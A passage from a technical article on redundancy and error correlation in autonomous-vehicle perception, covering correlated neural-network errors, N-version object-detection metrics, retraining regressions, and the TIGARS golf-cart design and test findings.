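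The researchers then added a penalty during training whenever one network repeated the other's mistake. A moderate penalty lowered ρ to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty lowered ρ to below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from more than 91% to about 72%.

The same trade-off appeared with five networks. After ordinary training, at least one of the five read the letter correctly in 96% of cases. A moderate penalty raised this to 97% and a strong one lowered it to 93%. If the networks' errors had been independent, the figure would have been almost 100%. Even the moderate penalty lowered the share of letters that at least three of the five read correctly, from 92% to 90%.

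Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation much more. The researchers rotated three-dimensional digits made of points to five angles and showed each network a flat image from one of them. The mean ρ fell to about 0.25. Individual networks correctly identified between 70% and 82% of the digits, and at least one of the five was right on 97%. Adding the penalty gave no further improvement in this test.

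The table converts these values of ρ into joint misses for two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | Both miss, per 10,000 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.0 |
| The earlier example with shared hard cases | 0.07 | 8.3 |
| Different views of 3D digits | 0.25 | 26 |
| Letters, separate training images | 0.58 | 58 |
| Letters, same training images | 0.71 | 71 |

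These are illustrations, since the networks in the experiments erred far more often than 1% of the time. If the correlations were the same at a 1% error rate, a second network trained on the same images would prevent fewer than a third of the first one's misses, and a network with a different view would prevent about three-quarters.

The finding that structure hardly matters may only reflect how similar the structures were. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on CIFAR-10, training all the models on the same 2,000 images. The errors of two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other models, such as decision-tree methods and simpler networks. Li and colleagues used few training images and did not try to make the models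 accurate, so part of the difference may come from weak models making mistakes that no good detector would make.

Researchers also looked at networks that start from the same pre-trained model, as two detectors in a car might. When they switched the pre-trained model, average error rates on different image collections tended to rise and fall together. This suggests that a poor starting model can weaken several systems at once. The comparison used average error rates on different tasks, so it does not show that two detectors built from the same model would miss the same pedestrian.

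None of these experiments pairs a camera with a LiDAR or a radar. The experiment with rotated digits comes closest, but all five views were computed from the same points, and there was no rain, glare or weak reflections. Gottschalk and colleagues say their results do not directly apply to physically different sensors. The correlation between such sensors could be lower or higher than 0.25.

### Several object detectors in a driving simulator

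A vehicle's detector must find several objects in each image, whereas a letter recogniser gives one answer per image. Fumio Machida's group at the University of Tsukuba has adapted the older theory to such systems, including in 2024 work on vehicle perception with Wen, Mendonça and Völp. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures that count errors object by object.

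For each image, they list all the real objects together with all the false detections by any detector. A detector makes an error on an item if it misses a real object or reports a false one. Then

Cov_OD = 1 − (average share of items on which every detector errs)

Cer_OD = 1 − (average share of items on which at least one detector errs)

The averages include all images. Cov_OD (coverage) is high when the detectors share few errors. Cer_OD (certainty) is high when they are often all correct at the same time.

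Nagao and Machida illustrate this with an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. They share an error only on the dog, so Cov_OD is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. At least one detector errs on the bicycle and on the dog, so Cer_OD is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Older measures that treat the whole image as right or wrong would give 0 for both, because neither detector found all three items.

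For any voting rule, they argue,

Cer_OD ≤ reliability ≤ Cov_OD

where reliability is the probability that the combined system does not output an error. No vote can recover an object that every detector missed, which gives the upper limit. No vote discards a correct detection on which all agree, which gives the lower one.

Simple rules may be unable to reach the upper limit. Suppose that the detector that missed the bicycle also reports a shadow as a car. There are now four items, and the detectors share an error only on the dog, so Cov_OD is 3/4. A system that accepts every detection gets the bicycle right but the shadow wrong, and one that accepts only detections on which both detectors agree does the opposite. Either system is right on two of the four items. Reaching 3/4 would require an adjudicator that picks the correct detector whenever the two disagree.

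The researchers tested these measures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They mounted five cameras side by side on a simulated car, 30 centimetres apart, and recorded 2,000 images from each in one virtual town. In one series of tests, they ran the same detector, a small network called YOLOv8n, on images from a growing number of cameras. In the other, they ran a growing number of different detectors on images from the central camera.

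They also combined the detections using three rules. The affirmative rule keeps every detection, the consensus rule keeps those from at least half of the detectors, and the unanimous rule keeps only those that all detectors agree on. With two detectors, the first two rules are the same. The table gives the resulting mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 1 that is higher when more real objects are found and there are fewer false detections.

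| System | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| Two detectors | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| Three detectors | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| Five detectors | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |
| Two cameras | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.332 |
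| Three cameras | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| Five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |

Adding a second detector cut the share of items on which the system had no correct answer from 19.4% to 9.6%. The same reduction required four extra cameras. However, this comparison puts the extra cameras at a disadvantage, because Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects visible from the central one. An object appears in a slightly different place from 60 centimetres to the side, so a correct detection there can count as an error. Real vehicles correct for each camera's position before combining the results.

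The mAP scores are less encouraging than the Cov_OD scores. Two detectors together scored 0.580, compared with 0.522 for YOLOv8n alone, but another detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588 alone. The best pair reached only 0.591 and the best group of three 0.593, both under the affirmative rule. The highest score in the table's detector series was 0.609, from four detectors with the consensus rule. So when misses and false detections both count, combining several detectors was barely better than using the best one. The right balance between misses and false detections might differ for a vehicle that uses the extra detections only for emergency braking, but neither Cov_OD nor mAP separates missed pedestrians from false alarms.

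Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three from seven detectors. They conclude that detectors with different structures cover one another's errors better than similar ones. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, left fewer shared errors (Cov_OD 0.929) than three detectors from the YOLO family (0.869). But structure does not reliably predict coverage, since the worst pair, SSD and YOLOv5n (0.842), also comes from different families.

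For a third detector, they recommend choosing one with a low Cer_OD with both existing detectors. Adding RT-DETR, which met this condition, to the best pair raised its score from 0.929 to 0.947, while the other four candidates raised it to between 0.934 and 0.941. A detector can also have a low Cer_OD because it makes many errors, so the rule is safe only among detectors of similar quality. Across the 35 groups, Cov_OD predicted mAP reasonably well when the system kept every detection, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation was 0.41 under the unanimous rule, which discards most of the benefit of diversity.

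### From frequent errors to rare misses

Small experiments like these can disprove independence, because a clear excess of shared errors is enough. Showing that correlation is low takes far more data. Suppose an engineer wants two detectors to miss the same pedestrian at most once in 10,000 encounters. If their errors could be assumed independent, each detector would need to encounter about 370 pedestrians without a miss to establish this with 95% confidence. To justify that assumption, though, the engineer must show that the correlation ρ is no larger than about 0.01. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so by the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues this takes about 27,000 pedestrians even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the pair directly takes about 30,000, which is only slightly more.

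The correlation may also change as detectors improve. In the letter and photograph experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. ρ fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 for the most uncertain group, depending on how the pair was trained, but was 0.99 or 1.0 for the most confident group, where the networks shared almost all of their few errors. Incorrect labels could explain part of this, since a network that reads a mislabelled letter correctly is counted as wrong. But the result could also mean that the errors left after years of improvement are the ones both channels make. Knight and Leveson considered a similar possibility for programs, that testing removes the unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones.

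Counting errors per image can also misrepresent how often detectors miss a demand, because a vehicle may record a pedestrian in dozens of successive images, and a detector that misses the person in one may recover in the next. If both detectors miss people only for an instant, the counts overstate the danger. But if a dark coat causes both to miss a pedestrian for three seconds, over thirty successive images, the vehicle may hit the person, and the counts don't distinguish this from thirty harmless errors spread over thirty pedestrians.

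The 2,000 simulated images from each camera amount to far fewer than 2,000 independent tests, because neighbouring images show much the same scene. A simulator also reproduces only the causes of failure that its developers have modelled, which may not include dirt on a lens or an unusual reflection. A simulator is better suited to comparing candidate pairs than to estimating how often a chosen pair will fail on the road.

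With recordings of 10,000 different pedestrians from real vehicles, engineers could usually distinguish independent errors from errors caused by the shared hard cases in the earlier example. To support a claim of one joint miss in a million, they would need recordings of about three million different pedestrians with no joint misses.

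## Ensembles of networks: offline tests and a model car

In most of the network experiments above, researchers trained the networks separately and then counted their shared errors. A developer can also plan the differences, so that one network in an ensemble handles the cases that another gets wrong. TIGARS, the British-Japanese project that built the experimental golf cart, tried two such designs, one to steer a model car and one to detect attacks in computer-network traffic. The project also found that retraining a network can make it fail on cases it used to get right, which matters if another channel depends on it for those cases.

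### How the networks in an ensemble come to differ

Developers can train an ensemble in parallel or in sequence. In parallel training, or bagging, each network learns from its own random sample of the training data, which leaves the differences between networks largely to chance. In sequential training, or boosting, developers train the networks one after another, giving more weight each time to the examples that earlier networks got wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend varying the development software as well as the networks' data and structure, since a fault in a shared tool could affect every network built with it.

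They also cite an earlier study of character recognition, *Distinct Failure Diversity in Multiversion Software* (Partridge and Krzanowski, 1997), which found that it matters whether networks make the same error as well as whether they fail on the same input. Suppose three networks read a 30 km/h sign. If one misreads it as 50 and another as 80, the vote has no majority and the vehicle can slow down as a precaution. If two read it as 80, they outvote the correct network. Missed pedestrians are like the second case, because two networks that miss a pedestrian both report an empty road and so always agree.

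### Specialist networks on a model car

A Donkey car is a radio-controlled car body in which a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap single-board computer, controls the motor and steering servo. Its open-source driving software uses TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks. Usually, a single network predicts a steering angle from each camera image.

The TIGARS researchers used three networks instead: one to tell straights from corners, and a steering specialist for each. Bloomfield and colleagues call this asymmetric diversity, but unlike a driver with a monitor, it divides the work without adding a second channel, because only one specialist steers at any moment and no other network checks the result.

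On an offline test bed, the researchers reported a "significant" improvement over a single network. They also noticed that the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. Their published note gives no figures for these results and refers to a longer project paper on experimentation from December 2019. *TIGARS*, a web page by Adelard, the consultancy that led the project, mentions such a paper but links only to the two collections of shorter notes. The figures do not appear to be public, so it is unknown how large the improvement was or whether "significant" refers to a statistical test.

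How well the specialists perform together depends heavily on how often the first network chooses the right one. Suppose a single general network steers badly on 5% of images, the right specialist on 2% and the wrong specialist on 40%. If the first network chooses wrongly 2% of the time, the car steers badly on 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 2.8% of images. If it chooses wrongly 10% of the time, the figure rises to 5.8%, which is worse than the general network. The two approaches perform equally well when the first network chooses wrongly about 8% of the time. Wrong choices would probably be most common where a straight runs into a corner and the steering has to change.

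An offline test can hide the consequences of such mistakes because the images are already recorded, so a bad steering angle does not change the next image. But a few bad angles in succession can take a moving car to a place, on or off the track, where none of the networks has had much training.

*Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Reda, El sheimy and Moussa, 2026) applies a similar idea to full-size vehicles, using a selection model to combine two object detectors, YOLO11 and RT-DETR. If a selector passes on only one detector's output, the system can still miss a pedestrian whom the other detector found.

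### A cascade for uncertain cases

For their other ensemble, Bloomfield and colleagues used CICIDS2017, a public dataset of communication sessions on a computer network. Each session is either clean or part of an attack. The network gives it a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 0 indicates an attack and a score near 1 a clean session. Many sessions fell in between, with scores from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers treated these as difficult demands and built a cascade around them:

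1. They trained Model 0 on half of the available data.
2. They ran Model 0 on the same training data and chose two limits, a and b. Examples that scored below a or above b counted as easy, and those between a and b as difficult.
3. They trained Model 1 on the difficult examples only. A developer can split these again in the same way to train a Model 2, and so on.
4. In use, Model 0 scores every session. If its score lies outside the range from a to b, the cascade accepts its answer. Otherwise the session goes to Model 1, and if that score is also uncertain, to Model 2, whose answer is final.

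The researchers report significant benefits over a single model but again give no figures. The table shows how the cascade would treat four invented attack sessions, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

| Attack | Model 0 score | Model 1 score | Model 2 score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.03 | Not consulted | Not consulted | Attack |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.05 | Not consulted | Attack |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 | Attack |
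| Fourth | 0.97 | Not consulted | Not consulted | Clean (wrong) |

In the last row, Model 0 is confidently wrong, and the later models cannot correct it. Suppose Model 0 gives confident scores to 9,000 of 10,000 sessions and gets 50 of them wrong. If it would also misclassify 300 of the 1,000 uncertain sessions, it makes 350 errors on its own. Adding a Model 1 that misclassifies a tenth of the uncertain sessions reduces the total to 150, but even a perfect Model 1 would leave the 50 confident errors. Widening the uncertain range between a and b would catch some of them, but if the range covered every possible score, Model 0 would contribute nothing.

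The training has the same weakness, because the researchers split the data by score regardless of whether the answer was right. An attack in the training data that Model 0 scored at 0.97 therefore counts as easy, and Model 1 is never trained on it. Standard boosting would give that example extra weight.

Bloomfield and colleagues read the score as an indication of difficulty, but it comes from one network, whereas difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense is an average over all possible versions. The score and that average can differ most when the network is confident but wrong. Sending every session to both models might not solve the problem either, since the networks of Gottschalk and colleagues shared nearly all their errors on the images they were most confident about.

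This is a serious limitation for obstacle detection. A cascade can help when the first detector reports half-hidden or badly lit people with low confidence. But a detector that misses a pedestrian completely may produce no box, and then there is no uncertain score to trigger the next network.

### Errors that appear after retraining

Bloomfield and colleagues found a side effect of retraining in the same traffic data. They took about a million sessions, trained a network on 40% of them, and then retrained it on those sessions plus another 40%. They tested the network before and after retraining on the remaining 170,603 sessions. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. The researchers call these errors "regression faults", after regression testing in software engineering, which checks that a repair has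 not broken something that used to work.

They stress that 784 is less than 0.5% of the test set. It is a much larger share of the remaining errors. The rounded accuracies imply the following approximate counts.

| | Correct after retraining | Wrong after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 165,900 | 784 |
| Wrong before | 3,000 | 920 |

Retraining corrected nearly four errors for each one it introduced, but about 46% of the retrained network's roughly 1,700 errors were new. The data were sessions on a computer network, and the proportions could be quite different for images of pedestrians. The researchers also found regression faults in ensembles, even though retraining improved the ensembles' accuracy and both of their error rates on average.

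Machine-learning researchers elsewhere study the same effect under the name of negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = (number of cases the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong) / (number of all cases)

For the TIGARS network it is 784/170,603, or 0.46%. The extra data may not have caused every flip. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) reports that negative flips occur even between successive passes through the training data for a single model, and that eliminating them is infeasible even on small datasets. To separate the effect of the extra data from that of further training, the TIGARS researchers would have needed a comparison network trained further without new data.

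An update can damage a model's robustness as well as its accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes individual samples on which a small, deliberate change to the input can fool the new model but could not fool the old one. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal this loss.

### How an update could remove cover for another sensor

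Bloomfield and colleagues see a particular danger when one channel measures distance with a stereo camera and a neural network, and the other uses LiDAR. The network may detect a class of obstacle that the LiDAR tends to miss. If retraining improves the camera's average score but makes the network miss that class too, the two channels will share a failure. TIGARS did not test this, but the researchers say their observations do not rule it out.

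A hypothetical example with 10,000 pedestrians shows how this could happen, assuming that retraining has the same effect on the camera as it had on the traffic network. The camera misses 230 people before the update and 100 after it, of whom 46 are new misses. The LiDAR misses the same 100 people before and after the update, mostly people in coats that absorb its pulses. Before the update, the camera detects 95 of those 100, so both channels miss 5. If 12 of the 46 new misses are people the LiDAR also misses because of their coats, and the update corrects only 2 of the original 5 joint misses, the number of people both channels miss rises from 5 to 15, while the camera's miss rate falls by more than half.

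This outcome requires the new misses to be concentrated among the pedestrians the LiDAR also misses. If they were spread evenly over all pedestrians, on average fewer than one of the 46 would fall among the LiDAR's 100 misses, and the update would probably do little harm to the pair. Nobody has established which pattern is typical. Bloomfield and colleagues note that no theory yet shows that the benefits of retraining always outweigh regression faults, or that they sometimes do not.

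Average scores are not enough to judge the detector in a particular vehicle. In *AdaptAV* (2026), for example, a system repeatedly retrains an object detector on driving images and sends each updated version to the vehicle. The detector's average precision eventually reached nearly 60%, but an updated version can score higher on average and still miss some objects that an earlier version detected.

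### Updates to driving perception

A better detector can still make many individual driving decisions worse. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) replaced one camera detector with another and examined the video frames in which the change affected braking. Across ten pairs of detectors, the replacement made the decision worse in 37% to 52% of those frames. Three of the replacements were clear upgrades that raised recall (the share of real objects found) from 0.50 to between 0.54 and 0.56. They still worsened 41% to 44% of the affected decisions when the system estimated distance from a single camera. Better detection helped overall mainly because the improvements were larger than the losses.

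The same paper tested a driving planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned manoeuvres on recorded scenes. Doubling the detector's image size from 320 to 640 pixels changed the planner's score in 1,004 of 12,146 cases, and 62% of those scores got worse. Almost all the changes involved how far the vehicle progressed, which is less serious than a collision. But 110 cases involved collisions that would be the vehicle's fault, and the larger images worsened the score in 43% of these. The experiments replace detectors or their settings instead of retraining one network on more data, so they support the general concern but don't measure the TIGARS effect.

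Updating one component can also disrupt the components that use its output. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies end-to-end driving in the CARLA simulator, where later parts of the model are trained on the internal features of a particular perception network. If a developer replaces only that network, the new features may not match what the later parts learned to use. The paper compares retraining everything downstream from scratch, fine-tuning it, and "stitching", which adds a small layer to make the new features compatible with the old components. Stitching is attractive because full retraining is expensive, and retraining more components creates more opportunities for regression faults.

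### Limiting the damage

Most methods for reducing negative flips come from image and text classification. One method, distillation, trains the new model partly to reproduce the old model's outputs. This preserves correct answers but can make new ones harder to learn. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses models that gain new categories, when flips are most likely. It protects the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the others in the old categories, but the model may learn the new categories less well. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the weights of the old and new models.

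According to *ELODI* (2022), averaging an ensemble of networks also lowers the negative flip rate without reducing accuracy, because it makes predictions steadier on the cases where single networks vary most. *ELODI* then tries to train one network to behave like the average, which would avoid the need to run them all.

Another approach keeps the old model and decides case by case whether to accept the new model's answer. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), a cautious strategy with a 10% budget for updates was tested on a difficult set of object photographs. It produced less than a hundredth as many negative flips as replacing every old prediction, but it also gained less accuracy.

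All these methods count every flip equally, but in a vehicle with two channels, the most dangerous flips are on obstacles that the other channel misses. A manufacturer could keep labelled recordings of pedestrians whom the LiDAR missed and run each new camera network on them before release. With 300 such pedestrians, the invented update above would raise the camera's misses from about 15 to about 45, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If the LiDAR misses 1% of pedestrians, finding those 300 would take recordings of about 30,000.

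The manufacturer could also run the old and new camera networks side by side and have the vehicle brake if either reports an obstacle. In the same example, this would leave 54 camera misses in 10,000, compared with 100 for the new network alone, and the vehicle would still brake for every obstacle that the old network detects. The vehicle would need enough computing power for both networks, and it would brake for the false detections of each.

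## The golf cart demonstrator: its design and what its tests found

TIGARS also studied a camera and a LiDAR working together on a full-size vehicle, a modified Yamaha golf cart called the TIGARS Experimental Vehicle (TEV). Adelard's partners in the project were City University of London, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Japanese company Witz. The team examined the cart's design to find out where existing methods fail to produce good evidence that a first-generation autonomous vehicle is safe.

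The researchers imagined the TEV as a taxi on private land. Similar carts already carry passengers on public streets. The Japan Times (2022) describes a seven-seat Yamaha cart that takes elderly residents to the supermarket in Nankadai, a neighbourhood near Osaka. It accelerates, turns and brakes by itself while following a magnetic track in the road, and a driver supervises it and sometimes steers around a parked car. That cart depends on the track and the driver for much of its safety. The TEV's designers relied more on sensors, since its automated systems had to detect obstacles and adjust the speed to the traffic ahead. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the TEV was a research vehicle, which its developers did not build to any automotive standard.

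### From camera image to target speed

The TEV's learned component is a version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a convolutional network that finds people, vehicles and other objects in a camera image. A RoboVision stereo camera and a LiDAR each measure distance, and fusion software combines these distances with the detected objects. An adaptive cruise control then sets the target speed. If the cart gets too close to the vehicle in front, it should slow down until the gap widens, and if an obstacle comes within a set safety distance, it should brake to a halt. The cart's response also depends on the type of object.

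The LiDAR is also part of a safety monitor that looks for objects in the camera's blind spot and overrides the cruise control if one is within the safety distance. The TEV therefore combines two of the arrangements described earlier, a parallel pair for measuring distance and a driver with a monitor. Both use the same LiDAR, so a fault in it can weaken both at once.

Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss a version of this architecture with two channels for object recognition, which they suggest could be two different convolutional networks. But their accounts of the tests and the software mention only YOLO, so the second network seems to have remained a proposal. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that a second network trained on the same images would have shared many of YOLO's errors.

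The two distance channels are less independent than they look because there is only one recognition network. The TEV used the LiDAR's distance as long as object detection had found a vehicle. If YOLO misses a car, the LiDAR may still measure the distance to it correctly, but the cruise control has no indication that the object at that distance is a vehicle. The monitor is then the only remaining safeguard, and the researchers describe its task as covering the blind spot.

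Suppose YOLO misses 100 of 10,000 cars ahead and the LiDAR gives a wrong distance for 10 of the others. The cruise control then responds wrongly to 110 cars. A stereo camera that caught every LiDAR error would reduce this to 100, and better distance measurement could not reduce it further. To reduce the remaining 100, the designer would have to let the LiDAR act without waiting for YOLO, or add a recognition channel that fails on different cars than YOLO does.

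### Which distance to believe

They argue that this arrangement would be undermined only if the stereo camera could be right when the LiDAR was wrong. Whether that is correct depends on what happens when the checker disagrees, as the table shows.

| LiDAR distance | Stereo distance | Checker only records the disagreement | Checker can stop the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct response | Correct response |
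| Correct | Wrong | Correct response | Needless stop |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong response | Safe stop |
| Wrong | Wrong by a similar amount | Wrong response | Wrong response |

If the checker only records disagreements, the cart follows the LiDAR in every row and the stereo camera prevents no accidents, though its records may help engineers find faults later. If the checker can stop the cart, it is useful when the LiDAR distance is wrong and the stereo distance is correct. The dangerous case is then the last row, in which the two channels agree on a wrong distance. The researchers' condition leaves out this common-cause failure, which diversity is meant to prevent, as well as the needless stops in the second row.

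As an example with invented numbers, suppose the cart meets 10,000 obstacles. The LiDAR overestimates the distance to 100 of them and the stereo camera gives a wrong distance for 500, including 40 for which both are wrong by a similar amount. With a checker that only records disagreements, the cart responds dangerously to 100 obstacles, as it would with the LiDAR alone. With a checker that can stop the cart, it responds dangerously to 40 and stops needlessly for 460. If the channels had failed independently, it would have responded dangerously to at most about 5. Bloomfield and colleagues call for a detailed analysis of the failure correlation between the two channels, which would be needed to find the real values.

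The adjudicator also needs a tolerance, because two sensors rarely give exactly the same distance. Suppose the LiDAR is exact and the stereo readings scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of half a metre. If the scatter is normally distributed and independent from image to image, a tolerance of 1 metre produces a false disagreement in 4.6% of images, or about one every two seconds at ten images a second. Raising the tolerance to 2 metres reduces this to about one every 26 minutes, but if the LiDAR then develops an error of 1.5 metres, the comparison misses it in about 84% of images. With stereo readings this noisy, the designer has to accept either frequent stops or a check that often misses real errors.

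### What happens when the camera image is lost

The TIGARS researchers examined the design with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team applies a list of guidewords to each flow of data between two components, asking, for instance, what would happen if the data did not arrive. For each deviation, the team records possible causes, the resulting hazard and any protection against it. The researchers included sabotage among the causes and assumed a skilled attacker who knew the system well, because anyone could buy such a vehicle once it was on sale and take it apart.

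The researchers concentrated on the connections to and from the learned parts, such as object detection and fusion. One of their published examples is the loss of the camera image, which could result from a hardware failure or from someone tampering with the lens. When the adaptive cruise control fails, the TEV makes an emergency stop. The researchers count these stops as a hazard if they happen too often, and note that stopping in the middle of a junction can be dangerous. They list a cross-check with the LiDAR and checks before each test as existing protections, and recommend adding two diagnostics, one to detect a dead camera feed and one to assess image quality.

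A dead camera feed is easy to detect because the software can raise an alarm if no new image arrives within, say, 0.3 seconds. Poor image quality is harder to detect and can be more dangerous. If mud covers part of the lens, images keep arriving, but YOLO may find nothing in them. The cruise control then receives the same input as it would on an empty road, so the cart may keep going when it should stop.

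A comparison with the LiDAR could reveal the problem. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the recognition and distance functions should be consistent, with a plausible distance when there is an object and no distance otherwise. A LiDAR that measured a solid object 5 metres ahead while YOLO found nothing would break this rule. But a LiDAR also receives reflections from walls, hedges and kerbs that YOLO may not recognise as objects. The designer would have to restrict the rule to points in the cart's path, or the check would raise alarms almost constantly.

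The LiDAR cross-check also depends on the software between the sensors and the brakes, which both sensors share. The researchers found that an attacker who sent false data to the planner, which sets the target speed, could make the cart hit obstacles that the LiDAR had detected. An ordinary software fault that corrupted this data might also cause a collision.

In a separate analysis, Bloomfield and colleagues ran the source code of YOLO, which an early prototype of the cart's speed control used, through Polyspace Bug Finder. This commercial tool checks for programming errors without running the program. It found memory leaks, which can eventually make a program crash, and places where the software might load wrong but plausible weights into the network. It also found that two parts of the code could access the same stored image at once. If this corrupted an image during recognition, YOLO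 might miss an object, label it wrongly or report one that was not there.

The possible image corruption was in demonstration code for a live webcam, and the researchers only assumed for their analysis that a vehicle might use that code. The findings show that a learned component can fail for reasons unrelated to its training, and that accuracy tests on recorded images may not reveal such failures, but they do not show that the TEV failed in this way. Bloomfield and colleagues advise any system that uses YOLO to check that it is still running and to move to a safe state if it is not. This would add another automatic stop to the TEV, so the designer would also have to consider how often it might stop the vehicle unnecessarily.

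### Tests on rollers

The researchers tested the TEV early in its development, partly to learn how well ordinary test methods work for a vehicle with a learned component. They based some tests on the design specification and others on failures, performance limits and misuse that their safety analysis had identified. They ran the tests in a driving simulator and in a room with a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a vehicle can drive without moving forward. To represent traffic, they placed a panel with a picture of a person or a car in front of the cart.

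Connecting the equipment took trial and error because the cart's documentation did not fully describe its wiring and connections. In the first test, there was no obstacle within braking distance, and the cart accelerated to its planned maximum speed and held it, as it should.

The tests with a vehicle ahead were almost impossible to run because YOLO rarely detected the printed car. The panel had a lot of white space around the picture, and YOLO often classified the whole panel as a "bed". It also sometimes labelled equipment in the room as a "fridge". The researchers thought the most likely cause was that YOLO had learned from pictures in different contexts. They suggested cutting away the white space or printing a picture of the car on a road.

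YOLO had often also reported "car", with a lower confidence. They therefore also suggested removing "bed" from its possible outputs and using the next-best label. This would probably improve the test results, but the network's weights would be unchanged, so it would be no better at recognising cars. It also wouldn't help with a real obstacle that resembled nothing on the remaining list, such as a bed that had fallen off a lorry, which would be dangerous whatever its label.

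The test used a picture on a panel instead of a real car, so its low detection rate is weak evidence of how YOLO would perform on a road. It does illustrate a weakness of the design, because the cruise control needs YOLO to find a vehicle before it can use the LiDAR distance. A wrong label can therefore prevent it from using a correct distance. A LiDAR can normally detect a solid panel without knowing what is printed on it. If the cart could brake for any solid object the LiDAR detected in its path, the wrong label would matter much less.

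The stereo distances were also unreliable. They matched poorly with YOLO's detections, especially at close range, and varied from one image to the next. Even when an object stood still at a safe distance, the system sometimes treated it as too close and sent a brake command. The published account doesn't identify which channel sent these commands. If the stereo readings caused them, the LiDAR's greater authority did not prevent them, and the stereo camera was more than an advisory channel.

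Such errors can arise when a box is combined with a distance map, because the box around a person usually includes some background. If 70% of its pixels show a person 3 metres away and 30% show a wall 10 metres away, the average distance is 5.1 metres. A small shift of the box changes the average even if nobody has moved. Using the median would give 3 metres but could fail if the background filled more than half the box. The researchers did not name a cause, but they concluded that the distance calculation needed improvement.

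After a single brake command, the cart unexpectedly could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, even if the target speed had risen in the meantime. One bad distance reading could therefore bring the TEV to a standstill. This behaviour came from the original cart, whose documentation did not mention it.

The tests also exposed two problems with the LiDAR monitor. The LiDAR sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or measured its distance poorly, so the researchers moved the obstacle until the LiDAR could detect it and send the brake signal. The cart then stopped much later than it should have, according to the LiDAR's log, and the researchers had not yet found out why.

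The first problem might be geometric. Suppose, using invented dimensions, that a LiDAR sits 1.5 metres above the ground and its lowest beam points 15 degrees downwards. Two metres ahead, that beam is still 96 centimetres above the ground and would pass over a small child. Four metres ahead, it is at 43 centimetres and would hit the same child. Moving an obstacle farther away can therefore make it visible. The adjusted test could confirm that the monitor braked for an obstacle it had detected. It could not establish that the monitor served its purpose of covering the region the camera could not see, because part of that region was apparently invisible to the LiDAR too.

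The late stop is a different kind of failure because the LiDAR captured the information in time, so the delay must have arisen somewhere between its data and the brakes. An engineer who assessed the LiDAR alone would have counted this as a successful detection.

### Why a small test room changes the results

The room was smaller than the spaces where the TEV was meant to drive, so the researchers reduced its speeds and distance thresholds in proportion. They found that this affected the timing of the whole system, which follows from the formula for stopping distance.

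For example, a cart travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), with a half-second delay and braking at 2.5 m/s², needs 7.5 metres to stop, of which it covers 2.5 metres before the brakes act and 5 metres while braking. At a quarter of the speed, it needs 0.94 metres, of which it covers 0.63 metres before the brakes act and 0.31 metres while braking. A quarter of the original threshold would be 1.88 metres, twice what the slower cart needs. The delay accounts for two-thirds of the stopping distance at the lower speed, compared with one-third at the higher speed.

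The scaled-down test therefore demands less of the brakes, but the stereo camera performed worse in it. The TEV's vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the distances in the original specification, and their readings began to vary widely only after the researchers scaled the tests down. Some of the scatter may therefore have come from using the camera at closer range than its designers intended. Bansal and colleagues' rule that stereo error grows with the square of distance would predict better readings at close range, so something else must have caused the scatter. One possible cause is that many stereo programs search for a matching point only within a limited shift between the two images, which a very close object can exceed.

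Because the cart was on rollers, it didn't get closer to the panel, however fast its wheels turned. The test could show whether the cart sent a brake command, but not directly whether it would have stopped in time.

### Tests in the ViViD simulator

The second setting was ViViD ("Virtualized Verification into automatic Driving"), a simulator that generates a virtual road and sends artificial sensor data to the TEV's software. The researchers could add vehicles and pedestrians and introduce faults into the sensor data.

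The LiDAR simulation was too slow to run in full, so the researchers used only the data within 15 degrees either side of straight ahead. They considered this acceptable because it did not affect the cases they were testing. This field of view is only about 2.7 metres wide at a distance of 5 metres, so a test with a pedestrian approaching from the side, or an obstacle beside the cart, would need a wider view.

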